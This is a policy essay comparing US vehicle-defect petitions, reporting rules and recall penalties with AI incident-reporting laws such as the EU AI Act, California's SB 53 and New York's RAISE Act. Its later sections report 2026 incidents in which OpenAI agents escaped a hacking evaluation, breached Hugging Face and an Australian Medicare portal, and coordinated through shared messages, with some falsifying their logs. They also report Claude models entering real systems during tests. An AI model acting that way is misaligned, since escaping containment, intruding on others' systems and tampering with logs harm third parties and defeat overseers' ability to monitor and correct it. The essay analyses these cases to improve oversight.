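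A denial benefits the manufacturer. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (2026) described the Lakafossis decision as removing the immediate risk of a large recall, though NHTSA was still examining Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla can also cite the government's detailed analysis if someone else blames a crash on the accelerator. It can't claim that NHTSA has certified its cars as safe, because the agency decided only that the evidence didn't justify an investigation.

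A denial can show that a rule is missing. In November 2025 NHTSA received a petition about the 2022 Model 3, whose electric doors can stop working when the car loses power. The front doors have a manual release, but the petitioner said it was hard to find and unlabelled, in breach of a federal standard. NHTSA accepted that a hidden release could trap people after a crash or fire, but it denied the petition. It had found only one complaint about this among some 179,000 cars, concerning the same car as the petition, and the standard has no requirement on where the release should be or how to label it.

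NHTSA denied the petition in July 2026, according to its *Emergency egress controls are not readily accessible and clearly identifiable* (2026). By then it had granted a separate petition asking for a new standard on door exits. A new standard is a sensible way to deal with a weakness that may affect many car models, but it wouldn't help current owners much, since new standards usually apply only to new vehicles. NHTSA also hasn't committed to issuing one.

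### How often do petitions succeed, and how late are the answers?

There is no good published figure for the share of petitions that NHTSA grants, or for the share that lead to a recall. In *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, Damavandi and Astvansh collected NHTSA's opening and closing documents from January 2009 to May 2021. Of the 577 investigations that closed, 309 (54%) led to at least one recall, but that figure combines petitions with other types of investigation. Of the 628 files that NHTSA opened, 443 were preliminary evaluations or engineering analyses, and the other 185 were a mixture of petitions, recall queries and other inquiries.

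The 54% therefore provides almost no information about petitions. When NHTSA grants a petition, it opens a new investigation, so a later recall may be recorded under a different number. Someone could probably calculate the true rate from the dataset by following each petition to its end. Some end quickly. For example, NHTSA denied a 2012 petition from the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, on the same day it opened a file on it.

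Petitions are rare. The Associated Press counted 15 from drivers between 2010 and August 2014. Judging by the file numbers, they are still rare but may be increasing. The door petition, which NHTSA opened on 23 December 2025, was DP25002, and the school-zone petition of October 2026 was DP26010. If NHTSA numbers these files in order, it opened two in nearly all of 2025 and ten in a little over nine months of 2026.

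NHTSA usually answers late. It missed the deadline on 12 of the 15 petitions that the Associated Press reviewed, and eight of them took more than a year. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023) that petitions in a sample of cases from 2018 and 2019 were open for 339 days on average. NHTSA took 331 days to grant one petition and 695 days to deny another. The only petition in the 2021 sample had been open for 175 days. NHTSA was also late in deciding the Tesla petitions, taking eight months on the door petition, nearly 13 months on Sparks's and almost three years on Lakafossis's.

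Some of the delay is understandable. NHTSA told the Associated Press that most petitions don't contain enough data to evaluate. Sparks kept adding complaints until December 2020, and ODI asked Tesla for more records as he did. ODI staff also told the Inspector General that some denials were late because managers needed more time to word them tactfully, which is a weaker explanation. NHTSA did publish its denials within the required 45 days of making a decision.

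The agency faces no penalty for answering a petition late, although it fines manufacturers for reporting defects late. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, suggested giving the agency more time for complex petitions, then cutting its budget or the administrator's salary if it still missed the deadline.

A delay in answering a petition can put lives at risk. In November 2009 the Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA to investigate fires in Jeep SUVs with fuel tanks behind the rear axle, after reports of 12 fires and one death. NHTSA granted the petition after more than nine months, five months past the deadline, and its investigation eventually found 51 fire deaths. Chrysler announced a recall in June 2013 and agreed to fit trailer hitches to protect the tanks in low-speed crashes, but maintained that the cars were no worse than comparable ones.

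The Center's director, Clarence Ditlow, said that at least 31 people had died in fiery rear crashes since the petition. Most of that time passed after NHTSA granted the petition, so answering on time would not by itself have prevented most of the deaths. But this petition did lead to an investigation and a recall.

### Why a court won't review a denial

In March 1985 the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to reopen an investigation into Ford cars built between 1966 and 1979. The Center alleged that their automatic transmissions could slip out of park and let the cars roll away. NHTSA had ended its first investigation with a settlement that required Ford to notify owners of a possible defect. The agency denied the petition that July because its head did not think the new evidence made a defect finding likely, and the Center sued.

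The Supreme Court ruled in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An agency has to consider, for example, whether its staff would be better used on another case, and a judge usually has no legal standard for assessing that choice. The presumption does not hold if Congress has set guidelines for when the agency must act. The Court left open whether an agency's own rules could have the same effect.

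NHTSA's rules at the time required it to grant a petition if its technical review found a "reasonable possibility" that it would issue the requested order. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held, by two votes to one, that judges could apply this test. Chief Judge Wald reasoned that the rule concerned only the likelihood of a defect and did not allow NHTSA to consider its resources. A court could therefore review whether NHTSA's conclusion was arbitrary, and could examine the evidence as well as the published reasons.

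The government argued that Congress had ruled out review when it deleted the right to sue from the 1974 bill. Wald answered that the deleted clause would have let a judge hear new evidence and decide the safety question afresh. Ordinary court review is much narrower, since the judge considers only the evidence the agency had and must uphold any decision that this evidence adequately supports. Judge Bork believed that Congress had meant to exclude review, but he dissented on the narrower ground that a court should look only at the agency's stated reasons.

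Bork then left the court, and NHTSA asked for a rehearing. With Judge Edwards in his place, the panel reversed the result in *Center for Auto Safety v. Elizabeth H. Dole, Secretary, Department of Transportation* (1988). Judge Mikva, who had sided with Wald the year before, joined Edwards. The two judges still held that nothing in the Safety Act prohibited review, and that an agency's own rules could give judges a standard to apply. But they now concluded that this rule let NHTSA consider its resources, its priorities and its prospects of proving a defect and winning in court. Because a judge could not tell how much weight each of these deserved, they held that courts could not review the denial.

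Wald objected that NHTSA had never cited limited resources in its published denials. It had turned down the Ford petition only for lack of new engineering evidence, and she thought the court should accept that as the agency's reason.

Her argument would be harder to make now. The current rule, which dates from 1995, mentions resources, priorities and the likelihood of success in litigation, and no longer includes the "reasonable possibility" test, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of agency action on the petition* shows. In practice, NHTSA still reasons much as it did before. It denied Sparks's petition because the data made an order unlikely, and did not cite a shortage of staff.

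In the 1988 case, NHTSA had already denied the petition. The court didn't decide whether courts can order the agency to answer an overdue one.

### Should NHTSA have the last word?

NHTSA can investigate very little at once, which is the best argument for leaving the decision to it. From 2018 to 2021 ODI opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year, according to the Inspector General. If a court forced one extra case on it, that would add about a twentieth to the total, and investigators would have to neglect something else. Petitions are also a poor guide to where the danger is. Nobody filed one about the General Motors ignition switches later linked to at least 13 deaths, while people have filed several about Tesla's pedals.

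The General Accounting Office's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1990) reports that Transportation Department officials feared court review would bring an onslaught of lawsuits and take engineers and lawyers away from the cases they had chosen. Ditlow replied that a petitioner would have to show that a denial was arbitrary, which is hard enough to discourage most people. From 1974 until then, petitioners had challenged only one denial in court. This is some evidence against a flood of lawsuits, though for the last few of those years *Chaney* had made a challenge look nearly hopeless. A Senate committee approved a right to court review in 1989, but the full Senate removed it before passing the bill.

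Ditlow thought the main benefit would come before anyone sued, because NHTSA would have to consider how a denial might look to the public. At present, if the agency fails to address a petition's main point, the worst it faces is another petition. This is a weakness because the value of the right to petition depends entirely on the quality of the answer.

Bork's narrower form of review would be a reasonable compromise. A judge would read only NHTSA's published reasons and could not order new tests or reweigh the crash data, but could send back a denial that failed to address the petitioner's main claim. If the agency was short of staff, it would only have to say so. Congress could write this into law, as it has provided for court review of petitions in some other fields. NHTSA could also bind itself through its own rules, since the 1988 court accepted that judges could enforce a clear enough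 standard in them.

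## What must a company report, and what starts its clock?

NHTSA learns what people outside a company know through petitions and complaints. The company can usually see a pattern first, because it has the warranty claims, the lawsuits and its engineers' own reports. US law therefore requires carmakers to report a safety defect once they determine that one exists, to submit figures every quarter whether or not they suspect a defect, and to report certain crashes involving automated driving within days of hearing about them.

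### Five working days from a decision

Under the Safety Act, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety. Under Part 573 of NHTSA's rules, it must file a report within five working days of that decision. The report must identify the vehicles, estimate what share of them have the defect, and describe the defect and the planned remedy. It must also include a chronology of the main events that led to the decision, with the dates when warranty claims and field reports came in.

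The deadline of five working days is strict, but the company largely controls when it starts. Engineers can know for years that a part fails before anyone with authority decides that the failures are a safety defect. General Motors engineers knew by 2005 that an ignition switch could slip out of position in a moving car, which shut off the engine and could disable the air bags. A GM committee decided on a recall on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, five working days later, so it met the deadline as counted from that decision.

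A company also has a reason not to put its conclusions in writing. In a 2008 training presentation, GM advised employees to write that a part "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective.

In 1983, at an early stage of the *X-cars* case, the trial judge held that the duty begins when a manufacturer determines, or should have determined, that it has a safety defect. NHTSA takes the same position, so a company can't postpone its duty by declining to reach a conclusion. The agency can compare the chronology with the company's internal documents and argue that the five days began long before the committee met.

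This standard lets NHTSA penalize a company for reporting a defect late, but only after the agency has learned of the defect some other way. It therefore gives a company little reason to report sooner if it expects no one to investigate.

### Figures every quarter

The second duty followed a case in which the companies knew much more than NHTSA did. In August 2000 Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers. The treads could peel off at speed, and the vehicles often rolled over when this happened. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Ford had started replacing tyres on Explorers in Saudi Arabia in 1999, but no law required it to tell NHTSA. Both companies also had injury claims that NHTSA had not seen.

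Congress responded with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law on 1 November 2000. NHTSA's regulations under the Act, in Part 579, require manufacturers to tell the agency within five working days of deciding on a safety recall abroad that covers vehicles or equipment also sold in the United States.

Carmakers must also send early warning reports. Every quarter, the larger ones list each claim that a defect caused a death or injury, and count property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports by component, such as brakes or steering. They also report how many vehicles they have made, so NHTSA can turn the counts into rates. The reports are due 60 days after the quarter ends, whether or not the company has decided that anything is wrong.

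Carmakers object to the reporting burden. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), wrote to NHTSA about a May 2023 report to Congress that proposed 24 changes to the system. The changes would extend reporting from 10 model years to 15, standardise field reports, and require the company to assess each reported death, injury or case of property damage and keep updating that assessment. The Alliance argued that NHTSA would receive millions of extra documents, few of them useful, and that the useful ones would be harder to find. It also argued that engineers would have to spend time filling in forms instead of investigating real problems.

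The Alliance also explained that the current system limits the burden on companies by having them report what a claim or complaint alleges on its face. If an owner complains about a fault and later makes a warranty claim for it, the company may report it twice, but it doesn't normally have to correct the first entry. The Alliance wanted to keep this arrangement, in which companies supply raw data early and NHTSA's experts analyse it.

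NHTSA drew the opposite conclusion from the weaknesses of the data. Because a bare count of brake complaints reveals little, it proposed making companies supply more of the explanation. That would give screeners more to work with, but the Alliance has a point that an assessment takes time and that a warning is only useful if it comes early. The Alliance's argument about cost is less convincing. It thought the changes would probably cost the industry, in which about 337 manufacturers report, more than $100 million a year, but it had no detailed estimate and criticised NHTSA for also lacking one.

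Company data can add to what ODI learns from complaints. For the corroded connector described earlier, ODI had 58 complaints, while the manufacturer had 2,424 warranty claims. But ODI learned how to interpret those claims by questioning the manufacturer and testing the part, so quarterly counts are more useful for deciding where to look than for working out what is wrong.

### Crashes involving automated driving

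NHTSA created the third duty in June 2021 with its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the impact. Since NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, companies have had five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly.

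The clock starts when the company has notice of the crash. Under the order, a news story, a customer's message or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. The company therefore can't delay its report until its engineers agree on whether the software was to blame. This avoids most disputes about what a company had determined and when.

NHTSA publishes the individual crash reports with some details removed. But the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, and NHTSA warns that its totals don't account for how much each company's cars are driven, so a company may report more crashes simply because it has more cars.

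### The duties on AI developers

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Developers that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts on the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it.

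Three American states have followed with their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them and supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws use much the same terms. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's SB 53, according to the privacy association IAPP, but kept a shorter reporting deadline. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists the deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

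Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The state's emergency management agency administers the Act in consultation with the attorney general, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The Act regulates "critical safety incidents", a term California and New York also use.

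| Duty | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle defects (Part 573) | A safety defect that the company has determined, or should have determined, exists | Five working days | NHTSA | The report |
| Early warning (Part 579) | Claims of death and injury, counts of complaints and repairs, vehicles made | Every quarter | NHTSA | Death, injury and damage claims, but not warranty or complaint counts |
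| Standing General Order | Crashes with automated driving in use | Five days from notice if serious, monthly for minor driverless crashes | NHTSA | Data on each crash |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Nothing routinely |
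| California's SB 53 | Injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, police or another suitable authority | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |

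Under all three AI laws in the table, a company's duty to report begins only after an incident. None requires anything like the early warning reports, in which a company sends its complaints and production figures before anyone has identified a problem.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did in 2026

The new laws had their first real test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the evaluation.

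Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the source. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing some days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and then announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. It also reported the breach to the AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

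The evaluation group METR later investigated with OpenAI's permission. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a place to leave one another messages, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. Some falsified parts of their own activity logs. METR examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity in May.

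In June an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". LawAI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office.

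Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

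Nobody seems to have died or been injured in these incidents, but in each one a model crossed a boundary that its developer had meant to keep in place. Car law would treat that much as it treats a brake that fails in an empty car park, where the lack of injuries matters less than whether the brake could fail the same way on a motorway.

### Why California didn't require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) largely supports his reading. It requires developers to report only the four types of critical safety incident it lists.

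One reportable incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, "that results in death or bodily injury". The breach didn't meet this definition because nobody had stolen OpenAI's weights. Another is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but the breach didn't qualify because it caused no death or bodily injury.

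The Act also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The definition includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's control, which describes the Hugging Face breach quite well. But the risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting any fall in a company's share price.

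The remaining type requires no injury and applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Agents that falsify their own logs come close to this, but the deception must also take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law's exception for evaluations applies to only one of the four types of incident, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exception doesn't cover it, although KQED reported that the law excludes this kind of evaluation. The remaining question is whether the incident showed materially increased risk, and a developer could honestly argue either side. Hundreds of agents had jointly broken into another company and some had tampered with their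 logs, which looks like evidence of increased risk. But the damage was far below the catastrophic scale in the Act, and a single episode may not show that such a catastrophe has become more likely.

The gap was deliberate. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, one change to the bill narrowed certain types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". After the breach, a spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the Act is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a sensible aim, but the threshold is so high that it also excludes the incidents California most needs to know about. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but a reporting rule that applies only after a death or a catastrophe produces very little evidence.

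LawAI points out another possible gap in SB 53, which applies only to incidents involving models above its computing threshold. Public information doesn't show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold will be able to do what models above it do now, and incidents involving them will fall outside the Act, however serious.

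After the breach, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The governor ordered officials to recommend a new definition that would include such incidents. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, blaming the breach on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). So California considered the breach serious enough for a lawsuit, although SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it.

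### Why Europe got a report, and might not get the next one

The European definition of a serious incident wasn't written for this situation either. The Act originally covered AI systems built for a particular purpose, and legislators didn't adapt the definition when they later added rules on general-purpose models. Of the four types of harm it lists, only serious harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face breach, but LawAI explains that "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

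The Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that cover serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. Both give the example of a model copying out its own weights, which suggests that they cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on it. Neither document binds a court, but OpenAI had signed the Code, and the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own reading.

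The Act's reporting duty probably covered the whole episode because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, took part. The Act covers models on the EU market, and it includes incidents to which a model contributes even indirectly. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that did most of the damage, and it would have had a much better argument for not reporting if only unreleased models had been involved.

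OpenAI's other incidents show how uncertain the duty to report is. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and the company did not report this to the AI Office. Agents also took over a little-used German wiki in the spring. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the wiki, although the event doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that neither the Commission nor OpenAI would say when the report arrived. The AI Office has since asked about these incidents, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met any deadline.

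The Medicare breach and the four Anthropic incidents would be treated much the same way. Without deaths, injuries or catastrophic losses, they fall below California's threshold unless someone can show that a model deceived its developer, and Anthropic found no such deception. In Europe, they could count as serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code if they were severe enough and the models were on the EU market. A developer could therefore find a reason to report them, but also several reasons not to.

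### How ordinary harm fares under the same laws

The summer's incidents all involved hacking, so proposals to amend the laws concentrate on that. Most people who use AI will never encounter a rogue agent, so it's worth checking whether the definitions also cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm in long conversations.

If a user died, the developer of a model with systemic risk would have to report it in the EU. The Act covers incidents that lead to a death "directly or indirectly", and the Code would give the developer ten days to report from when it reasonably suspected a link. In California the developer would not have to report the death, because nobody stole the weights, the model did not escape anyone's control in the usual sense or deceive its developer, and one death, or even ten, is far below the threshold of 50.

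A hiring tool that marks down women might be reportable in Europe as a breach of fundamental-rights law, but only if the model's developer is covered by these rules and knows about the bias. In California, the bias isn't a critical safety incident. If an agent deletes a customer's database, probably neither law would require a report, because the damage isn't physical in the sense the EU Act seems to require and is far below California's billion-dollar threshold.

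California wrote SB 53 for catastrophes, so it would be unfair to criticise the law for leaving out discrimination. But neither SB 53 nor any other American reporting law in the table covers the chatbot. The public would have to rely on the developer to volunteer the information or on a bereaved family to take legal action.

### Near misses should count

The most useful addition would be a category for near misses, where a safeguard fails but no serious harm follows. The Code of Practice already tells developers to consider near misses when they review their own safety procedures, but it requires them to report only serious incidents to the AI Office.

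LawAI proposes that California require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. These events are observable, so two engineers looking at the same records would usually agree on whether a model had left its test environment, though they might disagree about whether this "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

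Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare breach and probably the RubyGems episode. It might also have had to report the irregular activity in May, if that was a containment failure rather than odd behaviour within the rules. In that case, officials could have asked about OpenAI's test environment before agents left it and entered another company's systems.

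LawAI would also have developers report anything else they consider material to public safety. This is harmless as a supplement, but a reporting rule can't rely on it much because it depends on the developer's opinion. Carmakers have shown how slowly a company may conclude that its product is defective when that conclusion costs it money.

The reporting duty should cover every model a large developer trains, including internal models and those below the computing threshold. Otherwise a developer could run its riskiest experiments on models it never has to tell anyone about.

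### When the clock should start

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. A developer can discover in June that a model behaved deceptively and conclude only in August that the behaviour demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. If discovery means reaching that conclusion, the rule has the same weakness as Part 573, because the company can delay the deadline by delaying its own judgement.

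The clock should start when the developer has credible evidence that its model was involved in a reportable event. Better wording already exists in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which started the 72-hour clock when a developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The Code's test of reasonable suspicion is similar, and NHTSA's order on automated driving goes further by counting unverified allegations.

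Counting every allegation works for car crashes because crashes are fairly easy to recognise. People make all sorts of claims about chatbots, so a developer should have a chance to check that a transcript exists before its deadline begins, but the deadline shouldn't wait until it finishes its investigation. In the Hugging Face case, the clock would have started when OpenAI found records tying its agents to the intrusion, even if it didn't yet know which model had led the attack or why.

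Five days would be a reasonable deadline for a first report, which could be short and incomplete. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report later but doesn't require it to. The Code is better here because it requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. This also answers part of the Alliance's objection to endless updating, since the regular updates stop once the incident is resolved.

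If evidence starts the clock, a company can still delay reporting by not looking for any. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach about three months after it happened, and a delay like that can result from slow detection as well as slow disclosure. LawAI therefore recommends requiring developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. This would serve roughly the same purpose as the "should have known" standard for cars, but officials could also check the procedures before anything goes wrong.

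### Regular figures on complaints and use

Incident reports work well for events that someone notices, like a break-in. They're poor at revealing a fault that does a little harm in each of many conversations, because no single conversation may seem worth reporting. Finding such faults in AI requires an equivalent of the early warning system.

Each quarter, a large developer could report the number of complaints it received about self-harm, dangerous medical advice, discrimination, financial loss and unauthorised actions by agents, along with every claim that its model had caused a death or serious injury. It would break these down by model version and product, and give the number of conversations or agent tasks for each. Downstream companies receive many complaints, so they would have to pass them on to the developer.

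Suppose one chatbot attracts 60 complaints about encouraging self-harm in a quarter when it has 30 million long conversations, and another attracts 40 complaints in two million. The first has two complaints per million conversations and the second has 20, but an official who saw only the complaints would investigate the first. NHTSA's crash data on automated driving lacks the equivalent figure, miles driven. AI developers could report the number of conversations more easily than most carmakers can count miles, since they run the service and already record its use.

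A high complaint rate would justify questions but wouldn't prove a defect. A company with a prominent button for reporting harmful replies will collect more complaints than one that hides its contact form, and a news story can multiply complaints, as the film of the spinning X-car did. Officials should also watch for a rate that jumps between two versions of the same product, because both versions will have mostly the same customers and the same reporting button.

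### Could there be too many reports?

The Alliance's warning that useful data can get lost among the rest also applies to AI. Developers run huge numbers of tests in which they encourage models to misbehave. If every attempted escape counted as a near miss, a single evaluation might produce thousands of reports, and developers might respond by testing less.

The definition of a near miss should therefore include cases in which a safeguard fails or the model affects a real outside system. It should exclude attempts that a safeguard stops, and behaviour that stays inside a test designed to provoke it. By this definition, the Hugging Face attack is one near miss, not 700, and the many runs in which a model tried and failed to get out don't count.

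Developers' disclosures so far suggest that the number of reports would be manageable. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had made public 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The true number is probably higher, since OpenAI chose what to disclose. Each AI report would also take longer to understand than a vehicle complaint, but even ten times OpenAI's figure would be fewer than the roughly 200 complaints ODI receives on an average day.

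For the quarterly figures, the best protection is to have companies count complaints as they receive them, in a few clearly defined categories, and leave the analysis to the agency. The Alliance wanted NHTSA to keep this principle. A developer shouldn't have to write an assessment of every angry message, but it should have to keep the underlying conversations for a time, where privacy law allows, so that investigators can examine a sample if the numbers look bad.

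A developer that expects each report to lead to a fine will interpret the reporting rules as narrowly as it can. The Code of Practice addresses this by stating that reporting is not "an admission of wrongdoing", and LawAI suggests going further with something like aviation's protection for people who report. Full immunity would be too generous, because a developer could then release a dangerous model and escape penalties by reporting promptly. A better rule would protect the act of reporting but still hold the company responsible for the underlying fault, and would treat late reporting as a separate offence.

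## What happens to a company that reports or recalls late?

NHTSA can fine a carmaker that reports a defect late, delays a recall or leaves deaths out of its early warning reports. Most cases end in a settlement, and prosecutors have stepped in mainly when a company deceived its customers or the government. Congress has raised the maximum fine to many times what it was in 2000, but a large company could still save more by delaying a recall than it would expect to lose in fines.

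### How the fines add up

Section 30165 of Title 49 sets a maximum civil penalty for each violation and a cap on the total for "a related series of violations". In August 2026 these limits were $27,874 and $139,356,994, according to eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*. They normally rise with inflation every year, but OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that the 2025 amounts stay in force because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price data needed for the adjustment.

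Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, so the maximum fine for a late recall reaches the cap at about 5,000 vehicles. Larger recalls have the same maximum, which comes to about $225 per car for a recall of 620,000 cars.

The maximum penalty for an overdue report or an unanswered question is $27,874 a day, up to the same cap. A company that withheld one report for a year would owe at most about $10 million, and it would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap. If a company knowingly gives NHTSA false information after certifying it as accurate, the civil penalty specific to that violation is at most $1.36 million, about 1% of the maximum for a late recall. The company also risks prosecution, without which that penalty would be far too low.

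The cap was $800,000 before Congress amended the section in 2000, according to the statutory notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. Center for Auto Safety's *Auto Industry Fines* records that Takata, a maker of air bags and seat belts, paid $50,000 in 1997 for recalling seat belt buckles late. By 2012 the cap was $16.375 million. It rose to $17.35 million that December and to $35 million in October 2013, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

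Congress tripled the penalty cap to $105 million in December 2015, after the General Motors ignition switch scandal. The increase could take effect only once NHTSA had explained how it sets penalties, which it did in the Federal Register (2016).

Because the cap applies to each related series of violations, NHTSA can fine a company more than the cap in total by penalising different failures separately. Honda paid two penalties totalling $70 million when the cap was $35 million. The first was for failing to report 1,729 claims of death and injury between 2003 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, and the second was for failing to report warranty claims. The first penalty came to about $20,000 per unreported claim.

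### The main cases

The civil amounts below are the totals that NHTSA announced or agreed to, but companies did not have to pay some of them in full. The criminal amounts come from agreements with the Justice Department and include compensation. Cruise was General Motors' driverless taxi company.

| Company | Delay or failure | Harm or hazard | Civil penalty | Criminal payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
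| Toyota (2010, 2014) | Recalled sticking pedals about four months late; other recalls also late | A trapped pedal led to a crash that killed four people in 2009 | $48.8 million | $1.2 billion |
| General Motors (2014, 2015) | Recalled ignition switches about nine years after engineers knew of the fault | GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths | $35.4 million | $900 million |
| Honda (2015) | Left claims out of its reports for 11 years | 1,729 claims of death or injury | $70 million | None |
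| Fiat Chrysler (July 2015) | Late notices and inadequate repairs in more than 20 recalls | Included the Jeep fuel tank fires | $105 million | None |
| Fiat Chrysler (December 2015) | Incomplete early warning reports | Unreported deaths and injuries | $70 million | None |
| Takata (2015, 2017) | Reported defective air bag inflators late and gave carmakers false test data for years | More than 25 deaths in the United States | $200 million | $1 billion |
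| Hyundai (2020) | Two late recalls and inaccurate reports | Engines that could fail on the road | $140 million | None |
| Kia (2020) | One late recall and an inaccurate report | Engines that could fail on the road | $70 million | None |
| Volvo Group North America (2023) | Late recalls of trucks and buses, incomplete reports | Unreported deaths and injuries | $130 million | None |
| Ford (2024) | Late recall of rear-view cameras, incomplete reports | Drivers could lose the rear view | $165 million | None |
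| Cruise (2024) | Crash reports omitted that a car had dragged a pedestrian | One serious injury | $1.5 million | $500,000 |

The Ford case shows that a fine may have little to do with the number of people hurt. NHTSA contacted Ford in July 2020 about complaints of faulty cameras. A month later Ford showed the agency data on several 2020 models with high failure rates, and in September it recalled more than 620,000 vehicles, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Fines Ford $165M, Orders Overhaul of its Process for Issuing Recalls*. About a year after the recall, NHTSA began investigating the delay. Ford disputed the findings but accepted the settlement.

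NHTSA does not appear to have announced a comparable penalty for a late recall in 2025 or 2026, but it has continued to open investigations. Sidley's *Open for Business* (2025) counts 28 from the second half of March to the end of November 2025, compared with 21 in the same period of 2024. One of the 28 concerns an alleged failure to report crashes under the order on automated driving.

### What a company agrees to in a consent order

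NHTSA usually settles large cases through a consent order, a binding agreement that combines a penalty with changes to how the company handles defects. The company pays part of the penalty immediately. It may have to spend another part on safety work, and NHTSA may defer the rest as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

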